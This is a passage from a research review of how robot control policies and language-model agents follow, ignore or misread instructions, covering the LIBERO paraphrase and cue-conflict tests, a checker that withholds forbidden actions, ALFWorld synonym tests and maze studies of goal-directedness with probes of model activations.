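These shares are a poor guide to how much the robot's behaviour depends on the instruction. π0.5's share hardly varied between LIBERO suites, but replacing the instruction with a random sentence removed 15% of its success on the long tasks and 88% on LIBERO-Goal. On standard RoboTwin scenes, the share was below 2%, but a random sentence removed a third of its success.

In one example from the paper, the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words for BBQ sauce stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

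Fine-tuning also changed how the vectors were organised. Before it, π0.5's vectors for the instruction were similar when the requested object was the same. Afterwards, in the middle layers, they were similar when the scene was the same. To measure this, the researchers broke the vectors into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain:

U(scene) = R²(scene and target) − R²(target).

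Here R² is the share of variation that the listed factors explain. The researchers calculated U(target) in the same way. From the second layer onward, fine-tuning increased the scene's unique contribution and reduced the target's in all 12 components. This makes sense if training rewards a policy for recognising the scene, but the paper does not claim that the change caused the failures. Unlike Kharlapenko and colleagues, who altered the vectors of a planning model, the researchers did not alter these vectors to see whether the arm would then go elsewhere.

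### When a policy drops a redundant instruction

Xie and Alanwar tested whether robots' neglect of an instruction depends on what it adds to the scene. They used the cue-conflict method from research on human perception, in which two cues that normally agree point to different answers. Pfungst did the same when he gave the horse false signals. In Xie and Alanwar's test, the cues were the scene and the instruction. They kept the starting scene fixed, gave the instruction for another task that was possible there, and checked which task the robot completed. They also degraded the instructions in stages, down to gibberish and a blank instruction.

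They ran 21,350 attempts with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: completes the newly requested task | 97 | 97 |
| Goal: completes the task with gibberish or a blank | 10–13 | 7–12 |
| Object: completes the newly requested task | 0–1 | 28 |
| Object: completes the scene's usual task instead | 97–100 | 30 |
| Object: completes the usual task with gibberish or a blank | 97–100 | 62–72 |
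| Spatial: completes the usual task with gibberish or a blank | 61–64 | 76–79 |

OpenVLA-OFT followed nearly every new instruction when only the instruction indicated the task, but almost none when the layout alone already indicated a task. A single version trained on all four suites showed the same contrast, so the use of a separate policy for each suite does not fully explain it. The few successes with gibberish instructions on LIBERO-Goal occurred because the policy defaulted to turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, which was sometimes the correct task.

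π0.5 did not drop the redundant instruction entirely. When the scene and the instruction disagreed on LIBERO-Object, it completed the requested task 28% of the time, the usual one 30%, and neither 42%. The conflict itself seems to have spoiled many attempts. Whether a policy drops a redundant instruction or keeps some use of it therefore depends on more than the benchmark. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to the training recipe, though the two policies also differ in design.

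The suites also differ in their training demonstrations, which complicates the comparison. Every instruction in LIBERO-Goal came with demonstrations in that same scene. On LIBERO-Object, the robot had practised with the newly requested item only in other layouts, so it also needed an unfamiliar movement. The unfamiliar movement could explain some of the attempts in which π0.5 completed neither task. It cannot explain OpenVLA-OFT's results, because that model still completed the usual task and gibberish instructions made no difference to it.

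*Encoded but Not in Control* reports a much stronger bias toward the original object in π0.5, which completed the original task 69.5% of the time and the requested one 11.5%. Both studies used versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, and neither explains why their results differ. The tendency to favor the original task is well established, but its exact size in π0.5 remains uncertain.

Xie and Alanwar then tried to make a policy neglect its instructions just by making them redundant. They trained OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task, so that the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. The policy still followed 92% of conflicting instructions, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. With unreadable instructions, it completed the task indicated by the square only 7 to 8% of the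 time.

The policy had never learned to use the square. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the original model could already use instructions, so learning a new cue would not have helped in training. In LIBERO-Object, by contrast, the model's vision system could already represent the layout. If so, a policy would rely on whichever sufficient cue it can use first. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one failed manipulation and a pattern across three suites.

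### Forbidden and impossible commands

A robot's behavior should also change when an instruction tells it not to act. *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) introduces SAT-Bench, which keeps the image and the robot's state fixed while it changes the target, adds a prohibition or makes the command impossible. The benchmark compares the policy's first movement before and after the change.

Let a and a′ be the two movements. Their distance is

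D(a, a′) = ‖(a − a′) ⊘ σ‖,

where ⊘ divides each of the seven numbers by its usual spread σ. A change counts as a response if D exceeds a threshold that only 5% of harmless paraphrases exceed. A policy that reacts to a new target exactly as it reacts to a paraphrase would therefore score about 5%.

OpenVLA scored 6.8% when the instruction named a different object, and 7.7% when it identified the object by its position. Qwen2.5-VL, a separate vision-language model, found the object 95.8% of the time from the same image and description of its position, so the instructions were clear enough. Octo, another open policy, scored 42.7% with named objects, so the test can detect when a policy responds to the instruction.

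The correct first movement can be the same for two objects, for example if the arm has to come down before it turns. Jin and colleagues therefore also looked at objects in clearly different directions and at runs of 20 steps, and changing the instruction still did not reliably redirect the arm. Linear probes could recover the target from the internal vectors of OpenVLA, π0.5 and GR00T.

OpenVLA's movement stayed within the paraphrase threshold in 92.7% of cases when the command was blank, impossible, ambiguous or unsupported. This is close to the 95% expected if an invalid command had no more effect than a paraphrase. Octo's movement stayed within the threshold for 70.2% of 800 commands that told it to avoid an object, leave it alone or not perform the action. The other 29.8% of its responses are not necessarily refusals, because a movement towards another object can also exceed the threshold.

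### Remedies and their measured effects

More varied training helps robots handle reworded instructions. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful recordings with different cameras, lighting, backgrounds and instructions. Its overall success on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, but its score on reworded instructions rose only from 81.0% to 85.8%. They did not report whether the retrained policy followed swapped instructions, so the higher score on reworded instructions could come from better use of the scene.

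*Stable Language Guidance* combines two methods. During training, a language model supplies many paraphrases of each instruction. When the robot acts, the policy makes one prediction with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

s̃ = s(E, ∅) + γ [s(E, i) − s(E, ∅)].

Here s scores possible actions, ∅ means no instruction, and γ is slightly above 1. If the scene alone favours the nearest cup and the instruction favours a bowl, the adjustment gives the bowl more weight. Using both methods raised average success across the original and altered instructions in the paper's main test from 52.4% to 82.2% for π0 and from 75.9% to 87.0% for π0.5.

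Those averages are misleading as measures of instruction following because they include the blank instruction, on which π0 rose from 25.2% to 69.7%. A robot can complete a task from a blank instruction only by inferring the task from the scene, which is what the method is supposed to suppress. The formula cannot have produced this gain, because the difference in brackets is zero when the instruction is blank. Something about the training must have made the policy better at inferring the task from the scene.

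In a more relevant test, π0.5 got a little practice on two held-back LIBERO-Goal tasks. Both methods together raised its average success from 49.7% to 53.0%, while exaggerating the difference without the paraphrases lowered it to 48.0%. Xie and Alanwar report a larger gain in success, 11.3% on a benchmark with unfamiliar conditions, from a training objective by Lian and colleagues that forces part of the policy to use language.

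Jin and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and add a checker called VISA. It uses Qwen2.5-VL to identify the target, determine whether it exists, and work out which actions the instruction allows or forbids. VISA then passes on the policy's movement or withholds it. It reduced the share of invalid, template-built commands that the robot carried out from 92.7% to 2.8%, while letting 94.0% of normal commands through.

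VISA did less well on 300 invalid commands with freer wording, withholding 78.0% of them. Qwen withheld 87.0% when simply asked for a decision, and it also let more normal commands through. On the 800 prohibitions, however, VISA withheld all the forbidden actions, while Qwen withheld only 36.5% when asked directly. Using both methods together stopped every freely worded invalid command but let through only 92.2% of normal ones.

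A checker that stops a robot from fetching the wrong object still cannot make it fetch the right one, so an extended version of VISA chooses among several candidate movements. Over 100 steps, it reduced the share of runs that approached the wrong object from 72% to 60%.

### Reasoning models that control robots

A general reasoning model can also control a robot directly. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to do this. At each step, the model receives the camera images, reasons in writing and outputs where the gripper should go next. Ordinary control software then moves the arm. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, and rewarded it only for completing the task.

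The researchers compared it with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, taking π0.5's results from earlier work. In one test, the scene is familiar but the instruction is for a task that the robot did not train on in that scene. In another, the instruction stays the same but the objects' positions are swapped.

| Test | π0.5 (%) | Trained reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |
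| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8 | 57.5 |

π0.5 was better at the tasks it had practised and remained ahead when only the wording or the objects' appearance changed. It almost never completed a new task in a familiar scene. This does not contradict its 97% on swapped LIBERO-Goal instructions, because demonstrations had covered all of those tasks in that scene. It does mean that the 97% is weak evidence of a general ability to follow instructions. A policy could reach it by learning ten routines and which sentence calls for each one.

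The reasoning model lost about 17 points on both tests but still completed most of the new tasks. It too had trained on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial, where ignoring the instruction would have earned just as much reward. When training began, it already understood instructions but had yet to learn how to move the arm, which may be why it kept following them. That would fit Xie and Alanwar's suggestion that a model tends to rely on the cue it can already use. Tang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but their comparison changes the model, the training method and the use of written reasoning together, so it cannot show which change was responsible.

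OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm through the same interface, completed 80.6% of ordinary LIBERO tasks at its highest reasoning effort and 49.3% at medium effort. Unlike π0.5, it presumably had no demonstrations that paired each layout with one task. If so, it needed the instruction to know which object to move, and its score on the ordinary benchmark is better evidence of instruction following than π0.5's higher score.

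The trained Qwen model also worked on a real two-armed robot it had never encountered, succeeding in 18 of 30 trials, compared with none before training. However, it is slow, reasoning for about 4.3 seconds before an average move even on a very fast processor. At low effort, it writes roughly a quarter as much, but its success rate on LIBERO falls from 74.4% to 21.9%.

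## Household agents given reworded instructions

An agent's dependence on wording shows up only in tasks it cannot guess from the scene. In ALFWorld, the text-based house from the renaming tests, only the goal sentence tells the agent what to fetch and where to put it. LIBERO-Goal sets similar tasks for robot arms. In both, agents do fairly well when the action is reworded but often fail when an object is given another name.

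### One goal, 29 rewordings

ALFWorld builds all its goals from 12 templates, two for each of six kinds of chore, such as "put a [item] in [place]" and "heat some [item] and put it in [place]". Training and test goals use the same templates with different objects filled in, so any new phrasing is unfamiliar to an agent trained on them. The templates also let a tester change the action or the objects separately, which WebShop's free-form requests don't allow.

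*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* introduces a test called ALFWorld-Para, built from these templates. The test takes 226 goals and rewords the objects in two ways and the action in nine. Using each change alone and pairing every object change with every action change gives 2 + 9 + (2 × 9) = 29 types of rewording, for a total of 226 × 29 = 6,554 instructions. The house, the commands and the check for success stay the same.

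| What changes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | put a book in sidetable |
| Action, as a request | could you put a book in the sidetable? |
| Action, as a hint | the sidetable is currently missing a book |
| Objects, with added words | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| Objects, with synonyms | put a novel in the end table |
| Both | Could you set a novel in the end table? |

A language model wrote the rewordings. Three people judged a sample of 328, and after settling their disagreements the researchers counted 97.3% as keeping the meaning. The exceptions all came from word substitutions, such as "love apple" for "tomato" and "cackleberry" for "egg". The researchers deliberately kept these in the test, but they are too few to explain the results.

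### Synonyms do most of the damage

The team tested five general language models and eight agents trained in ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. The trained agents were versions of Qwen2.5, one for each combination of size (1.5 or 7 billion parameters) and training method (PPO, GRPO, GiGPO or StraTA). The table gives success rates for the larger trained agents, the model they started from, and four of the general models. The last two columns include goals with a reworded action as well.

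| Model | Original goals (%) | Only the action reworded (%) | Words added to object names (%) | Synonyms for object names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3, 24B | 80.7 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 82.1 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 63.9 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 31.4 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, before training | 24.2 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, PPO | 86.0 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 |
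| Qwen2.5, 7B, GRPO | 75.8 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, GiGPO | 95.8 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, StraTA | 92.1 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |

Across all the rewordings, models lost between 21% and 52% of their original success. The GiGPO agent beat Qwen3, a model twice its size, by 13.7 points on the original goals but by only 1.7 points on the reworded ones.

Most action rewordings reduced agents' success only slightly. Questions and hints reduced it more, since they leave the agent to infer that it should do something. Synonyms reduced it by far the most, partly because they replace the names of both the item and its destination, and an agent that doesn't recognize either one fails.

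Qwen2.5 could barely handle synonyms before training, so training did not take that ability away. Training raised the 7B model's success by 46 to 67 points when only the action was reworded, but by only 6 to 15 points with synonyms. Most of the agents' gains therefore depended on the names they had trained on.

The researchers found the same pattern in ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory. Four trained agents averaged 50.9 points with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 with reworded actions, and 29.9 with synonyms.

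### Knowing a name and binding it to an object

The researchers tested whether training on a few fixed sentences had made the models forget word meanings, such as that a novel is a book. They gave each model all 111 replacement names in the test and asked it to match each one to an entry in a list of all 82 ALFWorld object types. Random guessing would get 1.2% right. The 7B models got nearly 80% right and the 1.5B models about half, and reinforcement learning hardly changed either figure. The names that the 7B models consistently missed were mostly obscure, such as "bath tissue spindle" for a toilet paper hanger.

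According to the agents' records, the problem arises once the target is in view. Trained agents picked up the target at over 90% of the steps at which it was in view and not yet taken when the instructions used the original names, but at only 20 to 56% when they used synonyms. Because the measure counts steps, an agent that takes the object on its fifth opportunity scores 20%. A low figure can mean that agents took the object late as well as that they missed it.

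The researchers call the missing step binding, which means linking a phrase in the instruction to an object the agent has come across. Binding is harder than the quiz, which lists every candidate. An agent looking for a novel that finds "book 3" on the dining table has not seen the rest of the house, and a drawer could contain something labelled "novel". The agent has 50 steps to finish the chore, so it can't search everywhere before deciding.

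This explanation fits the results for the 7B models well. Each goal contains two names, so a model that recognizes four fifths of the names should recognize both in roughly 64% of goals. The trained 7B agents succeeded on only 11 to 20% of goals with synonyms. The evidence is weaker for the 1.5B models, because unfamiliar words could account for much of their failure. They recognize about half the names, so they would recognize both in roughly a quarter of goals, and the trained ones succeeded on 3 to 18%.

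### Translating the instruction during the search

The proposed remedy, BINDIntent, is a small program that rewrites the instruction while the agent explores. The agent itself does not change.

1. The program picks out the object names in the instruction, such as "novel".
2. At each step, it compares each name with the labels of all objects seen so far, using word vectors that place synonyms close together. The closest label is the current best match.
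3. It estimates p, the probability that an object not yet seen would be a worse match than this one. With k places still unexplored, the best match survives with probability P = pᵏ.
4. As P rises, the program becomes more likely to commit. Once it does, it replaces "novel" with "book" in the instruction.

If p is 0.9, P is only 0.35 with ten places left to explore and 0.81 with two. The program also accepts only exact matches at first, then more distant ones as the search goes on.

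BINDIntent raised the trained agents' success with synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 percentage points. The GiGPO agent with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.1% to 57.6% with synonyms and from 61.8% to 77.4% over all rewordings. Waiting for evidence before substituting an object was essential. A version that always substituted the closest object seen so far lowered the same agent's success on goals that kept the original names from 89.2% to 62.5%, because it settled on wrong objects before finding the right one.

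The gain may come partly from vocabulary that the word vectors supply and a small model may lack, so it does not prove that binding was the only problem. A fairer test of the model's own knowledge is to ask it, at every step, which of the objects seen so far the instruction refers to. This raised the GiGPO agent's success with synonyms to 23.9% and the StraTA agent's from 15.0% to 41.9%. The 7B models could evidently use more of what they knew when asked directly. The 1.5B models did worse overall with this method.

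BINDIntent also leaves the agent dependent on wording. The agent still needs the word "book", and the program supplies it. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the agent chooses its actions. A 3-billion-parameter household agent proposes several actions at each step, and a second trained model picks the best. Average success rose from 65% to 71%, but the test mixes rewordings, such as "yellow curved fruit" for a banana, with new kinds of chores. The average therefore does not show how much the method helps with wording.

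### The same test for robot arms

ALFWorld-Para adapts *LIBERO-Para*, an earlier test for robots. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) created *LIBERO-Para* by rewording the ten instructions of LIBERO-Goal to produce 4,092 new ones. They chose LIBERO-Goal because a robot needs the instruction to know which task to do.

The 43 types of rewording consist of three changes to the object, ten changes to the action, and the 30 combinations of the two. For example, "Turn on the stove" can become "Turn on the cooktop", "Go to the stove and turn it on" or "The stove is still off". Fifteen people judged a sample of 205 reworded instructions. For all but one, a majority agreed that the new wording asked for the same behaviour as the original. They disagreed most about indirect forms such as hints.

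A plain success rate gives the same credit for an easy rewording as for a hard one, so Kim and colleagues also propose a measure called PRIDE. It combines two similarities between the original and the new sentence. The first, S_K, takes each content word of the original, finds the most similar word in the new sentence and averages these similarities. The second, S_T, compares the sentences' grammatical trees:

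S_T = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (total nodes in both trees).

The distance between the sentences is then

D = 1 − (S_K + S_T) / 2.

A policy earns D for a success and nothing for a failure. Its PRIDE score is in effect the share of the available credit it earns.

"Carefully turn on the stove" has a distance of 0.06 from the original instruction, "Turn on the stove", and "Is the range hot yet?" has a distance of 0.65. Individual distances can be odd. "Turn on the range" scores 0.36, and more than half of this comes from a supposed difference in grammar, although its structure is identical to the original's, presumably because the parser made an error. PRIDE also ranks the seven policies in the same order as the plain success rate, so it adds little to the comparison.

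The next table shows success rates. The last two columns split the LIBERO-Para instructions by whether they keep the object's original name, and both include reworded actions.

| Policy | LIBERO-Goal (%) | LIBERO-Para (%) | Object name kept (%) | Synonym for object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
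| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| π0.5, with only its action part fine-tuned | 78.6 | 39.1 | 50.0 | 30.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 63.8 |

Replacing the object's name with a synonym lowered success by about 35 percentage points on average. Only extreme rewording of the action lowered it as much. Average success was 82.7% with the original action wording, 65 to 70% with an added or substituted word, 57 to 63% with a restructured sentence, and 48% with questions and hints. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks did not help, presumably because the extra tasks included no new names for the same objects.

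Robots may depend less on verbs because LIBERO-Goal hardly requires them. Kim and colleagues point out that each object allows only a few actions. Each of the ten instructions also mentions a different combination of objects, so a policy could identify all ten tasks from the nouns alone. For example, "bowl" and "plate" occur together in only one task, as do "wine bottle" and "rack". Rewording the verb might do much more harm in a kitchen where the robot must sometimes open a drawer and sometimes close it.

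Kim and colleagues also compared the path of the robot's hand in failed attempts with the average path in successful ones. Between 80% and 96% of failures strayed further from that average path than any successful attempt had. The robots therefore seldom failed by doing the right task badly, but the comparison doesn't show whether they went for another object or just wandered.

### Robots that ignore gibberish and robots that fail on paraphrases

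Zhou and colleagues watched a robot fetch the salad dressing when its instruction was a string of random letters, yet similar robots fail when "stove" becomes "cooktop". These results differ because of the test suite, the policy's training and the kind of rewording.

Li and colleagues explain the effect of the suite by measuring how much a policy depends on its instruction. Suppose a policy completes a task at rate S with the right instruction and at rate S_w with the instruction for another task in the same scene. A paraphrase that is no more misleading than the wrong instruction can lower success by at most S − S_w. If the scene reveals the task and the policy relies on the scene, this difference is close to zero and paraphrases can barely lower success. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 lost success to rewording only on LIBERO-Goal, where all of their success depended on the instruction.

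Training matters too, because the original OpenVLA needed its instruction on every suite. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the scene alone would have been enough to identify the task, a single rewording cut its success from 85.6% to 47.6%. OpenVLA-OFT has the same underlying model and learned from the same demonstrations, but it produces its movements differently and also receives the arm's position and images from a wrist camera. Li and colleagues' comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

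Two studies of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal found different drops in success because they reworded the instructions in different ways. Success fell by 10.4 points in Li and colleagues' tests, which kept the name of every object, and by 33.2 points on LIBERO-Para. On the LIBERO-Para instructions that also keep the object names, OpenVLA-OFT scored 90.0%, down 7.9 points from its usual 97.9%, a drop similar to the one Li and colleagues found.

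In the study by Li and colleagues, one author later judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases had changed the task, although a language model had approved them. The losses on the remaining paraphrases stayed within the original margins of error, so this does not overturn the result.

Li and colleagues also tried to repair the original OpenVLA without retraining it. They gave it three rewordings of the instruction at once and carried out the proposed movement closest to the others. This raised its success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 47.6% to 53.2%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. This method filters out errors that differ between wordings, but all three wordings were unfamiliar to the model, so many errors were shared.

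Training on paraphrases worked much better. After about an hour of extra training on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions, rewording no longer lowered OpenVLA's success. After the same amount of extra training with the original instructions, rewording still lowered it by 32 points. The improvement carried over to phrasings held out of training, and the policy still relied on its instruction as much as before. But these paraphrases kept the objects' names, so the policy might still fail on a different name, such as "cooktop".

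Some newer designs perform better on LIBERO-Para. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method that extracts the task's meaning in a separate step before the robot acts. It raised VLA-Adapter's success rate from 46.3% to 70.9% without training on any paraphrases. *CoBoVLA* (2026), which also separates language from movement, reached 81.1% with only 0.25 billion parameters, though its developers ran each paraphrase once instead of five times. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found success rates between 51% and 82% among recent policies. The policies ranked differently on LIBERO-Para than on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the robot sees, so handling new lighting and camera angles well doesn't guarantee handling new wording well.

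### What is known about frontier models

These failures all come from small or specially trained models. The largest model in the ALFWorld-Para tests has 24 billion parameters, and the seven LIBERO-Para policies have between 0.6 and 7.5 billion. Among the general models, size seems to help. Those with at least 14 billion parameters kept 41 to 58% of their original success rate when synonyms replaced the object names, while Llama 3.1 kept about 9%. Five models from different developers are too few to show whether the trend extends to frontier models.

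Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, report a small comparison that includes a frontier model of its time. In their system, ARCHITECT, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the instruction and writes a program for the robot. The program calls separate tools to find objects, plan a grasp and move the arm, and a person can correct it in ordinary language. They compared ARCHITECT with π0.5, which turns images and words directly into movements, on the task "Put the red apple in the pan", with the apple always in the same place.

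Both systems succeeded with the original sentence. Of eleven rewordings, including a shortened version and one full of typing errors, ARCHITECT succeeded with ten and π0.5 with five. ARCHITECT failed only on a long-winded version, on which π0.5 succeeded. π0.5 failed on "Relocate the fruit so that it sits on the pan", where ARCHITECT correctly worked out that "the fruit" was the apple.

π0.5's other results don't fit a simple dependence on object names. It succeeded with "apple on pan" but failed with "Take the apple and place it onto the pan", which names both objects. Chen and colleagues do not give the number of trials per sentence, and the reported success rates for these rewordings are all 0 or 100%, so some of the differences may be chance. Grasping is ARCHITECT's most common problem in general, and its one failure here may have had nothing to do with the wording. The two systems also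 differ in almost every respect, so the result can't be credited to Claude's language skills alone. But in ARCHITECT, a general language model interprets the sentence before any movement begins, and the tools that move the arm never have to cope with the user's phrasing.

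## Navigation agents in rotated mazes and under reversed directions

The household tests change only the wording of the instruction, but in navigation researchers can also rotate the maze and keep the instruction the same. A quarter turn makes a maze no harder, so an agent that plans its route should do as well as before, while one that depends on a familiar layout may get lost. Researchers can also reverse a direction in the instruction to test whether the agent changes its route when it should.

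### A text maze with a known best route

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model receives the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. It moves one square at a time and is instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. In tests where the researchers hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-5.1-Thinking both kept backtracking and walking into known dead ends, so the researchers could not tell whether the models lacked the ability or were not pursuing the goal.

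The grids had 7 to 15 squares per side and six densities of walls, from an empty room to a maze without loops. The researchers generated ten for each combination, 300 in all, and ran the agent ten times on each. A search algorithm called A* supplied the shortest routes, so they could grade every step. For a run of T steps, the action accuracy is

Acc = (1/T) Σₜ 1[aₜ ∈ Best(sₜ)],

where Best(sₜ) contains every step that begins a shortest route from the agent's square sₜ, and the bracket counts 1 if the agent's step aₜ is among them. They also measured how often the agent reached the goal within 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, and how far its mix of choices on each square differed from the best ones.

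Action accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. An agent that heads for the goal but plans imperfectly would show this pattern.

The researchers then changed each grid in four ways. They reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (turning rows into columns), or swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest route length, and none made a statistically significant difference to any measure. For success and action accuracy, the p-values lay between 0.18 and 0.95, and the largest effect size was 0.11.

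Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent relies on information relevant to the task rather than on incidental features of particular grids. Their test supports a narrower claim, because they tested only for a net change across all the pairs. Suppose an agent does well in corridors that run along a line of text but badly in corridors that run down the page. Rotation would make some mazes easier for it and others harder. If the original mazes were equally likely to run either way, the gains and losses would cancel, and the agent would pass despite a strong bias. A tester could detect this bias by comparing the absolute change in each pair with the absolute change between two sets of runs on an unaltered maze.

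Rotating a maze also leaves its format unchanged. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash mazes either as a list of connected squares or as a grid of characters. When told to reason step by step, the model solved 80 to 86% of the smaller mazes from the list but only 16 to 34% from the grid. The list includes every connection, whereas the model has to work them out from the grid, so the gap may come from the extra work of decoding, as with the renamed planning problems. Either way, an agent can do equally well however a maze is rotated and still depend heavily on the format.

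### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues found a weakness when they added objects to the mazes. In one kind of maze, the agent needs a key to open a locked door that blocks the way. A second kind has a key but no door, so the key is useless. A third has two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The researchers planned 100 runs of each kind, and ran the two-route mazes again without the key.

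| Maze | Reached the goal (%) | Action accuracy (%) | Picked up the key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9 | 97.2 | 17.0 |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4 | 76.0 | 67.3 |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5 | 74.3 | – |

The agent handled the door perfectly, so it could make a necessary detour, but it also collected the useless key in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because games often require them, and that it does not always suppress this association when a key is not needed.

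The two-route maze is weak evidence for this explanation. Both routes are equally short, so taking the key does not make the trip longer. An agent choosing at random would take the key about half the time, and 67% is probably too high for luck alone. However, an agent with no interest in keys may still have habits, such as going up before going right. If the key tended to lie on the side the agent favours, habit could account for the result. How often the agent takes the same route in the runs without the key could settle this, but the paper does not give that rate.

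The paper reports that paths with and without the key shared 65.6% of their squares on average, and treats this as a sign of the key's influence. But two runs without the key would also differ whenever the agent chose different routes, so the figure should be compared with the overlap between such runs. Success dropped from 75.5% to 71.4%, a difference of about four runs, which could easily be chance.

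The maze with no door is better evidence because a detour for the key breaks the request to use as few steps as possible, so indifference between equally good routes can't explain it. Only about 3% of the agent's steps were non-optimal, and 75% of those moved towards the key. The paper's text describes this as the agent deviating towards the key in 75% of cases, which makes the deviations sound far more common than they were.

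The prompt may also have led the agent to pick up the key. The published prompt for these mazes explains at length how keys and doors work and says, under the word "Important", that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. It also states at every step whether the agent is carrying a key. An agent could take the useless key because it misapplied these instructions, even if games in its training data had no influence.

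Renaming the object could help separate the explanations. If it were called a "dax" but had the same rules, an agent misled by the rules should still collect it, while one drawn by the word "key" should no longer do so. A tester could also keep the word and remove the rules.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how an attraction to keys can arise in training. An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting keys it did not need. The researchers could trace this habit to its cause because they controlled the agent's training, whereas explaining GPT-OSS-20B's behavior requires guessing what was in an enormous body of text.

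### What the model's activations add

An agent that takes a wrong step may not be pursuing the goal, or it may have misjudged where the goal is. To investigate, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal vectors, or activations. A probe received the activations from just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was on that square. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

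A probe made from a small neural network identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe managed 39% at best. The better probe recognised the goal square 83 to 99% of the time, but it also labelled many neighbouring squares as the goal. Arghal and colleagues report on their conference poster that only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal on the largest grids were correct. Its single best guess was still less than two squares from the goal on average.

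The researchers then worked out the best steps on the decoded maps. On average, 58% of the steps that were mistakes in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone could not have distinguished the two explanations, since both predict the same wrong steps.

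The 58% is hard to judge without a comparison. In open areas, two of the four possible steps often lie on a shortest route, so even an unrelated map would make many mistakes look correct. The reverse calculation is also evidence against the decoded maps. Of the steps that were wrong on the map, between 61% and 87% were right in the real maze, depending on its size. The agent evidently had information that the probe missed, perhaps because it could look at the grid again while reasoning.

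After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy at recovering the maze's map from its activations fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's accuracy at predicting the agent's next step rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Probes could therefore recover less detail about the maze once the model had settled on a step.

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, as with the robot policies that encoded the requested object but reached for another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that such information may be left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, probes could read the count from some vectors that no longer affected the answer, but could read little from others that did affect it.

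To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a maze where they had moved the agent or the goal, so that a different step was correct. Copying one layer at a time never changed the agent's step in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers together did change it, but according to the main text only at the tokens of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it the other maze, so the result does not establish that the decoded map guides the agent.

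In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of this kind in programming tasks. They located an encoding of the model's next sub-goal and transplanted it into another setting, such as a different programming language. The model then carried out the same operation using different code. This shows that the encoding influences what the model does and isn't tied to particular words.

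The maze probes also could not show whether the model represented the useless key as something like a goal, because their categories were agent, goal, wall, open square and padding.

### Three edits to a route through a building

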